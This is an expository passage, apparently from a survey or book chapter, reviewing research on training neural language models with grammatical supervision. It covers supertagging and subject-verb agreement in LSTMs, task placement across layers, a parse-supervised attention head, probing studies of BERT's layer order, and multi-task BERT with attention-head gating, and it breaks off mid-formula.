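Their network is a left-to-right LSTM with 500 units. One output layer predicts the number of the coming verb, and another predicts the supertag of each word. Some supertags are uncertain because the network has no access to later words. At "ate" in "John ate the apple", for example, the input so far doesn't show whether an object will follow. The agreement examples came from Wikipedia, with 20 percent of the corpus used for training and 10 percent for testing. The supertags came from the annotated corpus of about 49,000 sentences.

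For joint training, Enguehard and colleagues averaged each task's loss over its examples and combined the two averages:

L = L₁ / (1 + r) + r L₂ / (1 + r)

Here L₁ is the supertagging loss, L₂ is the agreement loss, and r is the weight of agreement relative to supertagging. At r = 1, each loss has a weight of 1/2. At r = 100, supertagging has a weight of 1/101 and agreement has a weight of 100/101. Dividing by 1 + r makes the weights sum to 1 without changing which network weights minimise the loss.

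When the two tasks have equal weights, supertagging has more influence because its loss is larger. A uniform guess among 1,363 supertags has a loss of 10.4 bits, while a guess between singular and plural has a loss of 1 bit. For a network that guesses, with equal weights (r = 1), supertagging contributes 5.2 bits to the combined loss and agreement contributes 0.5. At r = 100, they contribute 0.1 and 0.99. Enguehard and colleagues could not know the best balance in advance, so they trained joint networks at r = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

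Training first on supertags and then on agreement removes the need to choose r. This worked about as well as joint training at the best r and took less time, so all further tagging experiments used it. It also makes the benefit easier to interpret. The second phase contains no supertags, so any advantage over a network trained only on agreement must come from weights learned in the first phase.

### How much the tags helped

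Training with supertags lowered the error rate on agreement from 2.04 percent to 1.24 percent, a reduction of about 39 percent. The starting figure is surprisingly high, given that the 2016 LSTM reached 0.83 percent with a tenth as many units and no tagging. The studies used different training sets, optimisation methods and stopping rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, 2.04 percent was probably not the best result possible from agreement labels alone, and better optimisation might have produced some of the same gain.

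The benefit was larger when agreement examples were scarce. Enguehard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 percent of the agreement corpus and compared supertags with ordinary part-of-speech tags. They removed the distinction between singular and plural nouns and verbs from the part-of-speech tags because it would have revealed part of the answer. Supertags do not mark number, so they needed no such change. The table shows accuracy on sentences with four attractors, averaged over five runs.

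| Training before the agreement task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 40.1 |
| Supertagging | 51.2 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the network without tagging was consistently misled. Supertagging removed this bias and raised accuracy by a large margin, 30.8 points, but only to 51.2 percent. A score this close to chance is no evidence that the network could reliably find the subject of such sentences.

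Part-of-speech tags alone produced 19.7 points of the gain, or nearly two-thirds, so most of the benefit did not require labels as detailed as supertags. Learning to label nouns, verbs and prepositions may be enough to help an LSTM track where one phrase ends and another begins. The remaining 11.1 points are better evidence that detailed syntactic categories help.

Enguehard and colleagues did not first train a comparison network on arbitrary tags, so some of the gain may have come from extra training on more sentences. This objection applies less to the advantage of supertags over part-of-speech tags, since both networks were trained on tagging before they learned agreement.

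Agreement training helped supertagging less than supertagging helped agreement. It did not improve supertagging with the full supertag corpus, and in joint training supertagging got worse as r increased. With only 10 percent of the supertag corpus, prior agreement training raised accuracy from 73.4 to 76.3 percent, still below the 83.1 percent reached with the full corpus and no agreement training. The imbalance makes sense, because a supertagged sentence has a detailed label for every word, while an agreement example has only one label with two possible values.

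### Relative clauses

To see which errors tagging removed, Enguehard and colleagues took sentence openings from psycholinguistic experiments. One set, by Bock and Cutting, compares a prepositional phrase with a relative clause:

- "The demo tape(s) from the popular rock singer(s)..."
- "The demo tape(s) that promoted the popular rock singer(s)..."

Each of the 24 pairs appeared in all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. The networks had no difficulty when both nouns had the same number. When the numbers differed, the network trained only on agreement made many more errors after a relative clause than after a prepositional phrase, a difference that people in the original experiment did not show. Supertag training greatly reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

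The second set used relative clauses without "that". After "The players the coach", the next verb belongs to "coach", and after "The players the coach likes the best", it belongs to "players". Both networks did well on the inner verb, which agrees with the nearest noun and so can be predicted without representing the clause structure. They made more errors on the outer verb, and supertagging helped less than it had with the first set. Enguehard and colleagues suggest that the attractor is less harmful here because it isn't immediately before the verb, so the network without tagging made fewer errors that supertagging could correct.

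The same LSTM design therefore made fewer errors on complex sentences when it had more grammatical supervision. Enguehard and colleagues took this as evidence that insufficient supervision had caused the earlier failures. The inference holds for the errors that disappeared, since the same architecture was able to avoid them. The remaining errors could still come from the architecture, too few labels or poor optimisation.

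Their result shows what an LSTM can learn, but not what the network encoded before it saw the tags. Linzen and colleagues had already found some sensitivity to clauses in their number-prediction network. They compared openings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". One unit tracked the first noun's number throughout the prepositional phrase, but at "that" it reset and began to track the second noun. In longer clauses, the unit gradually stopped making this distinction, though another unit continued to mark that the current word was inside a relative clause. Supertag training may have strengthened such partial encodings or created new ones, and accuracy on agreement does not show which.

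### Changing a language model's word probabilities

It is no surprise that an output layer trained on agreement can predict agreement. Enguehard and colleagues also tested whether the training affected an output that received no number labels. They trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict the next word and the number of the coming verb together. The training set had 60,680 sentences, all with at least one noun between subject and verb. They then set the agreement layer aside and looked only at the word probabilities. For a sentence beginning "the dogs", they calculated

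p(correct) = p(are) / (p(are) + p(is))

and counted a value above 0.5 as correct. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.01, for instance, the result would be 0.75.

The model trained only to predict words scored slightly above chance and below the rule of agreeing with the last noun. The model trained jointly at r = 100 scored almost as high as the agreement layer. Its scores were somewhat lower, but still good, when Enguehard and colleagues compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb tags that replaced rare words in the vocabulary.

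This is better evidence that the network used the information than a high probe score would be. The word layer learned only from the words in the text and shared only the encoder with the agreement layer, so agreement training must have changed the encoder's states in a way that the word layer could use. Learning to predict words also raised the agreement layer's accuracy, from 90.2 to 92.6 percent.

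Unlike supertags, agreement labels are almost present in raw text. If the next word is "are", the label is "plural". An ordinary language model's loss therefore already rewards correct agreement, but each verb is only one word among many. The agreement task adds information about which words are present-tense verbs and which of their forms are plural, and with r = 100 it gives this distinction much more weight. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that a small language model can represent agreement when its training gives agreement enough weight.

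It is less clear whether this improvement makes the model worse at language modelling. Language models are usually scored by perplexity, which measures their uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a uniform choice among 50 words, or about 5.6 bits per word, and lower is better. Enguehard and colleagues reported that joint training did not clearly improve perplexity. They examined this most closely at r = 0.01, where language modelling has 99 percent of the weight, and found that the average loss over three runs differed from that of ordinary language modelling by 0.015. To see whether this could be chance, they trained the model from 20 random initialisations and estimated that averages of three runs have a standard deviation of 0.011, which is similar in size to the difference.

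The model whose word probabilities were consistent with agreement was at the opposite extreme, with language modelling at 1 percent of the weight. Enguehard and colleagues plotted perplexity for the different weights on a scale from 45 to 70 and mentioned a possible improvement only for small r. The higher perplexities therefore presumably belong to larger r, which would mean that r = 100 made general word prediction noticeably worse. They quoted no loss for that model in their discussion, so "no improvement in perplexity" does not imply that agreement improved without making word prediction worse.

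Their optimisation method, AdaGrad, probably limited the damage. It adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its past error signals, so multiplying a loss by a constant has little effect on weights trained only by that loss. The word layer could therefore keep learning at r = 100. The shared encoder was not protected in this way, because most of its error signal came from agreement.

A later study with a larger network gives figures for a similar trade-off. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) trained LSTMs to predict next words and supertags, weighting the two tasks equally. They wanted to separate how surprising a word is from how surprising its grammatical role is, to predict where readers slow down. Their four models had perplexities of 74.8 to 75.7, compared with 52.0 for the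 best earlier model with the same LSTM size trained only on language modelling, a difference of a little over half a bit of uncertainty per word. Supertagging may not account for all of this difference, since they also added newspaper text to the training data and tested on Wikipedia.

### Learning agreement from words alone

The earlier model with a perplexity of 52.0 came from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, challenged the view that an LSTM needs explicit grammatical labels to learn agreement. For each of four languages, they trained 68 LSTM configurations on a Wikipedia sample of 90 million words and punctuation marks, then selected the five with the lowest perplexity. The larger LSTMs had two layers of 650 units, whereas Enguehard's language model had 50 units and was trained on 60,680 sentences.

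The researchers took test sentences from annotated corpora, with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. They also made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing its content words with others of the same grammatical type, so that the models could not rely on meaning. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the models still had to prefer "finds" to "find".

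| Language | Original sentences tested | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5 percent on the originals and 88.4 percent on the nonsense sentences, so the Italian models were only about 3 points behind. An LSTM limited to five words at a time scored 81.8 and 78.0 percent in Italian, which suggests the full models used information from further back.

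The English results are less convincing. They come from 41 original sentences and only two constructions. When a clause stood between subject and verb, accuracy was 89.6 percent on the originals but 68.7 percent on the nonsense versions, so the English models seem to have relied partly on which nouns and verbs usually go together. In the other construction, some sentences were ambiguous. For example, both "need" and "needs" can follow "if you have any questions or", because "needs" can be a noun.

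Gulordava and colleagues therefore also tested their English model on sentences from the 2016 study with up to four attractors. It did much better than the Google language model and came close to the LSTM trained directly on verb number. This result undermines the 2016 conclusion that language modelling is insufficient, and weakens a claim by Enguehard and colleagues that the design of recurrent networks prevents them from learning adequate syntactic representations from unannotated text. Their small language model scored near chance with 50 units and about 60,000 training sentences, but larger, better-tuned models learned much more.

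Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Google model was much larger and had been trained on about a billion words. Gulordava and colleagues pointed to careful tuning but did not establish which choices mattered. In all four languages, configurations with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. By contrast, a high weight on an extra task can improve either word prediction or grammar while making the other worse.

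Supertags could still be useful to a language model of this size. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, trained the 650-unit LSTM on the same English text in two ways, with language modeling alone and with language modeling and supertagging weighted equally. They tested the models on about 350,000 minimal pairs made from templates. These covered subject-verb agreement, pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "any" and "ever" that usually need a negative context.

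Supertagging improved overall accuracy even after training on 90 million words, but the model remained well below human participants. Accuracy rose from 94 to 100 percent on simple sentences such as "The author laughs", but fell from 99 to 93 percent on sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the verb also comes immediately after its subject. When two verbs shared a subject, as in "The senator smiles and laughs", accuracy was 90 percent with or without supertagging. The extra labels therefore did not simply add to the grammatical knowledge the model already had.

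### Many tasks within language modelling

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to understand how a network could learn a rare construction without separate labels for it. To predict words well, a language model has to learn word order, agreement and many other regularities at the same time. Weber and colleagues treat these regularities as tasks that share one network and one loss, and ask whether learning one helps with another.

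Weber and colleagues tested this on words such as "any" and "ever", not on agreement. English allows "Nobody has ever been there" but not "Somebody has ever been there". They treated each of nine kinds of context that permit these words, including negation, questions and conditionals, as a separate task. They used the same LSTM design and English corpus as Gulordava and colleagues. In one test, the model had to give "ever" a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes".

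For each context, Weber and colleagues counted how many examples the model saw before it reached 95 percent of its final accuracy. Rarer contexts needed fewer examples, with a correlation of 0.89 between frequency and the number of examples needed. This fits the idea that the model reused what it had learned from common contexts, but the correlation could also arise without transfer. If every context took equally long to learn, the model would have seen fewer examples of the rare ones by the time it learned them. Weber and colleagues recognised a related problem, that the model has also learned more about language in general by the time a rare context appears.

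A second experiment provides stronger evidence. It used nine versions of the training corpus, each of which kept words such as "ever" in only one of nine contexts. Neutral sentences of the same length replaced the sentences with the other contexts, so the total amount of text stayed the same. In seven of the nine contexts, a model trained on the full corpus learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than one that saw only that context. The benefit tended to be larger for rarer contexts (correlation 0.76).

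Agreement might work the same way, with frequent sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" helping a model learn the rarer ones with relative clauses. To test this, a researcher could adapt the experiment to substitute neutral text for sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb, then see whether the model became worse at agreement across relative clauses.

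## Supervising grammar at a chosen layer or attention head

In the agreement experiments, the output layers for supertags and verb number drew on the same LSTM states. In a deeper network, the researcher can attach a grammatical output layer to any layer. Its error signal changes that layer and those below it, but not those above. Finding the tags at the chosen layer with a probe is therefore weak evidence of where the network would have encoded them without supervision. The effect on another task is more informative, since the researcher can move the supervision to a different layer and keep everything else the same.

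### Part-of-speech labels at the first or last layer

Earlier multi-task networks for language attached every task to the top layer. Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, tested whether a simpler task should go lower. Their network has three LSTM layers in each direction. One stack processes the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. Joining the two states for word i at layer ℓ gives a single vector, v_i^(ℓ). The classifier f_t for task t takes its input from a layer ℓ(t) that the researcher chooses:

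label of word i = f_t(v_i^(ℓ(t)))

Each training step picks a random task and a random sentence labeled for that task, then updates the task's classifier and layers 1 to ℓ(t). With part-of-speech tagging at layer 1 and chunking at layer 3, both tasks update layer 1 and the word vectors beneath it, but only chunking updates layers 2 and 3.

Søgaard and Goldberg paired part-of-speech tagging with either chunking or supertagging on newspaper text and always attached the harder task to layer 3. The chunking score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of correct phrases that the system finds).

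| Part-of-speech labels | Chunking (F1) | Supertagging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28 | 91.04 |
| At layer 3 | 95.30 | 92.94 |
| At layer 1 | 95.56 | 93.26 |

Most of the improvement in supertagging came from adding part-of-speech labels at all. Adding them at layer 3 raised the score by 1.90 points, and moving them to layer 1 raised it by another 0.32. For chunking, the labels made almost no difference at layer 3 and added 0.28 points at layer 1. Søgaard and Goldberg report a significant improvement over the network without part-of-speech labels, but they don't report a significance test comparing layer 1 with layer 3.

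Tagging at the lower layer also worked better when the chunking labels came from newswire and the part-of-speech labels came from the same kind of text as the test data. With tagging at layer 1, chunking F1 rose by 0.50 points on broadcasts, 0.19 on broadcast news, 1.44 on magazines and 0.42 on weblogs. With tagging at layer 3, only the magazine score improved by more than 0.1 points, and that score comes from a single file. The lower layer did better in all six comparisons, though the differences are small.

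Søgaard and Goldberg's explanation is that chunking can build on a representation of parts of speech in a lower layer. Another possible explanation is that layer 3 works better when it is used for only one task. They did not test the reverse arrangement, with chunking at layer 1 and tagging at layer 3, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the second is right, tagging should benefit from having the upper layers to itself.

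They checked how well each network could learn random chunk labels. With 22 possible labels, guessing is right 4.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was 1.298 times that rate without tagging, 1.034 times with tagging at layer 3, and 0.990 times with tagging at layer 1. Tagging therefore made the network less able to memorise noise, so some of the benefit may be regularisation. But multi-task training with named entities or broad word-sense categories brought no improvement, which counts against the idea that any extra task would help.

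### A longer sequence of tasks

*A Joint Many-Task Model* (Hashimoto, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) extended the design to five layers with one task each: part-of-speech tagging, chunking, dependency parsing, rating how closely two sentences are related in meaning, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Each layer receives the original word vectors, the states of the layer below and a summary of the labels predicted by lower layers. If the tagger gives "ate" a 90 percent chance of being a verb and 10 percent of being a noun, the summary is 0.9 times a learned verb vector plus 0.1 times a learned noun vector. To stop one task from overwriting another, training penalizes large changes in the shared weights from their values after the previous task.

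The most controlled test of where to attach each task used only the three syntactic tasks and removed the label summaries and the extra copies of the word vectors. One version attached one task to each of layers 1, 2 and 3, and the other attached all three to layer 3. Both had the same number of weights. With separate layers, chunking F1 was 97.41 rather than 96.52, and parsing UAS was 94.13 rather than 93.59. Part-of-speech accuracy was also 0.25 points higher, even though tagging, the simplest task, had only one layer.

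Whether the upper layers needed the states of the lower ones is less clear. When Hashimoto and colleagues cut the connections that pass those states upwards in the full model, UAS fell only from 94.51 to 94.38. Removing the label summaries instead lowered it to 94.09. The upper layers could therefore get most of the help from explicit predictions and the shared word vectors. Not every task depended on the grammatical layers, either. Entailment accuracy was 81.8 percent for a network trained on that task alone, 86.2 percent with all five tasks, and 86.8 percent with just the two sentence-pair tasks.

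### An attention head that finds the governing word

In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) used grammatical labels to train a single attention head. The main task was to label who did what to whom. Their encoder is a transformer with 10 or 12 layers of eight heads each. An earlier layer predicts each word's part of speech and whether it is a predicate, meaning a word such as "ate" that has roles to fill. In a later layer, one head learns to attend from each word to its syntactic parent, the word that governs it.

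An ordinary head scores a pair of words by the dot product of a query and a key. The parse head puts a learned matrix U between them:

A = softmax(Q U Kᵀ)

The entry A[t, q] is the attention weight from word t to word q, and the model uses it as the probability that q governs t. In "John ate the apple", training pushes the weights from "apple" to "ate" and from "the" to "apple" towards 1. The root, "ate", attends to itself. The head's output for a word is then close to the value vector of its governing word, and later layers receive it together with the outputs of the seven ordinary heads.

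The model minimises the sum of four losses, averaged over the T words of the sentence:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ Σ_f log P(role_ft | G, V, x) + log P(pos_t | x) + λ₁ log P(parent_t | x) + λ₂ log P(relation_t | G, x) ]

Here x is the sentence, f runs over its predicates, G is the correct parse, and V is the set of correct predicates. The terms cover the semantic roles, the combined part-of-speech and predicate label, the governing word, and the name of the grammatical relation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the two parsing losses.

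The role term contains G because, during training, the model replaces the head's attention weights with the correct parse before passing anything to the upper layers. The upper layers therefore learn to assign roles from correct parses, and mistakes in the roles give the head no direct signal about which word governs which. After training, a researcher can let the head use its own parse or replace its weights with the correct parse or one from another program.

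The table gives F1 on role labelling for each choice. The baseline has no parse head but still learns parts of speech and predicates, so the comparison isolates the effect of the parse head. The first three columns use GloVe word vectors, which stay the same for a given word in every context, and the last uses ELMo vectors. The Brown corpus tests the model on text unlike the news it was trained on.

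| Parse in the head | Development set | News test | Brown test | Development set, ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parse head | 82.39 | 83.72 | 71.51 | 85.26 |
| Model's own parse | 82.24 | 83.61 | 71.91 | 85.35 |
| External parser | 83.58 | 84.99 | 74.66 | 85.17 |
| Correct parse | 86.81 | not reported | not reported | 87.63 |

With GloVe vectors, training the network to parse barely improved its role labelling when it used its own parses, probably because the upper layers were trained on perfect trees and then received imperfect ones. The external parser was more accurate on the news test, with a UAS of 96.5 against 94.9, and its parses raised role-labelling F1 by 1.4 points. With ELMo vectors, the model's own parser reached 96.3, and replacing it helped much less. On the Brown test with ELMo vectors, the model's own parses did raise F1, from 76.35 to 78.05.

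### Changing the parse and nothing else

The external and correct parses went into the same trained network without further training. Only one matrix of attention weights and whatever depends on it changed, so any change in the predicted roles must come from the parse. A probe cannot establish that the parse affects the predictions, because the layers above might not use the information the probe finds.

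The evidence is stronger when the swap can make the parse worse as well as better. Strubell and colleagues grouped the development sentences by which parser got the whole tree right. These are the results on their second corpus, which includes broadcasts, conversation and web text as well as news.

| Who parsed the sentence correctly | Share of sentences (%) | Role F1, own parse | Role F1, external parse |
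|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37 | 76.37 | 76.33 |
| External parser only | 10 | 72.38 | 79.65 |
| Model only | 4 | 85.50 | 75.62 |
| Neither | 49 | 65.10 | 66.55 |

Replacing a wrong parse with a correct one raised F1 by 7.3 points, and the reverse swap lowered it by 9.9. When both parses were correct, swapping them made almost no difference. On the first corpus, the same two swaps raised F1 by 2.6 points and lowered it by 2.0. The groups with only one correct parse are small, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if the role labels depend on the head.

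Much of the remaining advantage of correct parses came from finding the boundaries of phrases. In "John ate the apple on the table", the thing eaten is "the apple on the table" if "on the table" describes the apple, and only "the apple" if it describes where John ate. About half of the errors that split or merged phrases involved prepositional phrases like this one. With the correct parse, the number of errors fell substantially, but that proportion stayed the same.

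The swap shows that this network uses the parse at this head. It does not show that an ordinary transformer would, because training supplied correct parses at that head and so trained the upper layers to rely on them. The gain from the correct parse also does not measure how much syntax the network already had, since part of the human-annotated tree is new information. Later experiments assigned several tasks to the same heads, or rewarded and penalised syntactic attention during pretraining, to study networks with fewer constraints on where they represent grammar.

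### The order of tasks in BERT

Søgaard and Goldberg arranged their tasks in the order of a traditional language-processing system, which tags words, then parses sentences, then works out meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for the same order in BERT, which nobody had arranged that way. They probed frozen BERT models on eight tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words in question, so it had to rely on BERT for information about the rest of the sentence.

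They measured location in two ways. In the first, a probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

The weights s_ℓ are positive, sum to 1 and are learned along with the probe, while γ is an overall scale. The "centre of gravity", Σ ℓ s_ℓ, is the average layer under these weights. The second measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer ℓ, then

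expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

where the sums start at layer 1. If three layers added 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer would be (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 1.5. What a probe can do from the bare word vectors at layer 0 does not count.

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. The two measures gave quite different depths. The largest improvements usually came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and his co-authors suggest that early layers can resolve many easy cases from shallow cues, while harder cases are resolved in later layers.

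The order is an average, and single sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer BERT first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3 they labelled it as the one being beaten, and over layers 3 to 7 they changed its label from place to organisation (the sports team). The semantic role was therefore clear before the type of name. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", an example from the same study's poster, the probes changed the label of "today" from common noun to part of a proper name at layers 3 to 5.

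### Does the order survive a statistical test?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that the evidence for this order is inconclusive. They mainly object to averaging layer numbers, because the step from layer 2 to 3 may not be comparable to the step from 20 to 21. An average is also misleading when a property has no particular location. If every layer of a 24-layer network contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5. The task would then seem to come after one that improved mostly in the first few layers, even though both began at layer 1.

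In the published figures, improvement on all eight tasks peaked in the first four layers, and on six of them in the very first. Niu and colleagues found that the expected layer correlated strongly with the traditional order (0.93), but so did a measure of how unevenly the improvement was distributed over layers (−0.87). The centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32, which was not significant. Semantic tasks may therefore rank late because their information is spread more evenly across layers, not because BERT begins processing them later.

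They also re-examined a 2019 claim by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah that BERT has surface information such as sentence length in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the top layers. Across ten probing tasks, the rank correlation between the best layer and this order was 0.60, but fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Differences between layers could also be tiny. For verb tense, which counts as a semantic task in that study, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

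Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate attention weights for layers and for words in each sentence. They trained it on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The correlation with the supposed order was 0.50 for all the tasks and 0.13 for the syntactic and semantic ones alone. The layer given the most weight varied with the sentence and the random seed. The word given the most weight was much more stable, with the tense probe attending to the verb or its ending and the subject-number probe attending to the subject.

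GridLoc tests Jawahar's tasks on the 12-layer BERT, so it doesn't directly rerun the eight tasks that Tenney and his co-authors used. Researchers also disagree about how far attention weights identify what a classifier relies on. The objection to the averages doesn't depend on GridLoc, though. It weakens the claim that syntax and semantics occupy successive stages, but not the more basic finding that surface properties are easier to read from lower layers.

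### What a layer number can mean

Saying that a network handles parts of speech at a low layer could mean that a probe can read them from that layer, that supervising that layer with part-of-speech labels helps another task most, or that the network computes them at that layer. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

A probe can read information from a layer that did not compute it. Across the whole set of sentences from which Tenney and his co-authors chose their examples, 89 percent of the part-of-speech tags predicted from BERT were already correct at layer 0, before any attention layer. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can learn it from the word's identity. A transformer layer also adds its output to the vector it receives, so information computed at layer 4 can still be readable at layer 10. The layer with the best score may only be the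 one where other information interferes least.

Søgaard and Goldberg trained a three-layer LSTM on a second task, and the success of part-of-speech labels at layer 1 doesn't show where the network would have encoded parts of speech without them. The resemblance to BERT's order is suggestive, but researchers chose the layer in the LSTM and measured it in BERT. To connect the two results, one could train the LSTM on chunking alone, probe every layer for parts of speech, and check whether the layer where the probe predicts them best is also the best place to add the labels. The probe would also need an untrained LSTM for comparison, as in Zhang and Bowman's study.

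Finding where a network computes a property requires changing its internal states. Strubell and colleagues could do this cleanly because they knew which attention head held the parse. In an ordinary pretrained network, a researcher could replace the state of one word at one layer with a state from a similar sentence, such as one whose subject is plural instead of singular, and check whether the predicted verb changes. If it does, later layers use something in that state. Repeating the test across words and layers would narrow down where the information arises and where it moves.

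Much recent work on large models is still about readability. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, coded 56 probing studies by where syntactic information was easiest to detect, and middle layers were the most common location. It cautions that studies draw the boundary between "middle" and "upper" differently. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a partial separation of syntax from semantics using only linear methods, and calls the kind of linguistic processing in the deeper layers an open question. According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), researchers who assign linguistic functions to layers still mainly study BERT. That study used BERT for its own experiments on syntactic and semantic tasks partly for this reason, and partly because decoder models, which generate text from left to right, are better suited to open-ended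 tasks that are hard to divide into syntax and semantics.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that models with more readable parse trees were not reliably better at choosing grammatical sentences. It used structural probes, which look for a transformation of the word vectors that makes distances between words match their distances in the parse tree. Across the models, which included the decoder GPT-2, parsing accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models in the first half of the network. The study then tested whether the probe score at each model's best layer predicted the model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs. None of its three kinds of syntactic probe had a significant overall effect. For individual grammatical phenomena, the only significant correlations were for agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to.

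The layer where a property is readable can also change for reasons unrelated to grammatical supervision. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) probed a language model at nine depths, from layer 0 to layer 32, for whether a word was a noun, verb or adjective. It compared the original model with versions given further training, either ordinary or enriched with information about concepts. One enriched version, "dictionary", gained 1.76 percentage points at layer 32, but most of that gain also appeared without the enrichment: the matched model with ordinary further training gained 1.52 points there. Both gained 1.23 points at layer 12. A researcher who adds grammatical labels at a chosen layer and then finds grammar easier to read elsewhere needs a matched model trained without those labels to tell whether they caused the change.

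## Five linguistic tasks trained into one BERT

Probing studies found that parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and named entities can all be read from the same frozen BERT, though not always most easily at the same layer. In *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, He and Choi (2021) trained a single BERT to produce all five kinds of label at once, and found that BERT generally did better when trained on one task at a time. They concluded that the tasks compete for the same attention heads.

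### One encoder and five decoders

The five tasks are part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, dependency parsing, constituency parsing and semantic role labelling. They share one encoder, the smaller BERT, which has 144 attention heads. Each task has its own decoder, the part of the network that turns the encoder's vectors into labels. Training on any of the five tasks can change heads anywhere in the encoder, whereas Søgaard and Goldberg had attached simpler tasks to lower layers.

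The labels come from OntoNotes 5, a corpus of news, broadcasts, conversations and web text with several kinds of annotation on the same sentences. Training on a second task therefore adds labels but hardly any new text. Dependency parsing and constituency parsing also overlap heavily, because researchers use rules to convert this corpus's constituency trees into dependency trees.

Training draws tasks at random, so successive updates to the encoder can come from different tasks. The losses need balancing because the task with the larger loss would otherwise tend to dominate the encoder's training, as supertagging could when Enguehard and colleagues combined it with agreement. Balancing reduces this problem, but equal losses can still change the encoder by different amounts, so some of the difference between joint and separate training may depend on the balance chosen.

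### Small losses from joint training

The table compares BERT trained on one task with BERT trained on all five.

| Task | Measure | One task | Five tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Accuracy | 98.32 | 98.25 | −0.07 |
| Dependency parsing | Attachment score | 94.24 | 93.84 | −0.40 |
| Semantic role labelling | F1 | 82.93 | 82.30 | −0.63 |

The parsing difference amounts to one more wrong attachment in every 250 words, and the tagging difference to seven more wrong tags in every 10,000 words.

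He and Choi trained each model three times, because scores vary with the random seed. With so few runs, a difference passes the usual 5 percent significance test only if it is at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs (assuming that both models vary equally). That standard deviation would have to be below 0.03 points for the tagging difference to pass, below 0.18 for parsing, and below 0.28 for role labelling. Chance could easily explain the tagging difference but is less likely to explain the other two, since scores on a corpus of more than a million words should not usually vary that much between runs.

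He and Choi also trained BERT on pairs of tasks, and none of the ten pairs raised the scores of both tasks. This was true even of dependency and constituency parsing, whose labels describe much the same structure. If a partner task had no real effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, both scores in a pair would rise a quarter of the time. The chance of no such pair among ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, if the pairs were independent. They are not, because each single-task score is the baseline for four pairs, so the pattern is only moderate evidence that training tasks together generally lowers scores.

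Results on other pretrained encoders were less consistent. With RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, training on all five tasks improved named entity recognition. With ELECTRA, pairing tagging with either named entity recognition or role labelling improved both tasks in the pair, although the gains in tagging were within the variation between runs. A network's pretraining therefore seems to affect whether two linguistic tasks interfere with each other.

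### Switching off attention heads

To find out which heads each task needs, He and Choi gave every head a learned gate. The gate multiplies the head's output before the layer combines its heads:

layer output = Σ_h g_h · output_h

At g_h = 1 the head works normally, and at g_h = 0 it contributes nothing. Training adds a penalty for open gates to the task loss:

L = L_task + μ Σ_h P(g_h ≠ 0)

P(g_h ≠ 0) is the probability that head h stays at least partly on, and μ sets the penalty for keeping it on. A head tends to switch off if it lowers the task loss by less than its penalty.

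A plain on-off switch is hard to train, because a small change in its setting usually changes nothing and so gives no error signal. The standard solution is to make the gate random and adjustable during training. For each head, the procedure draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / β)

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

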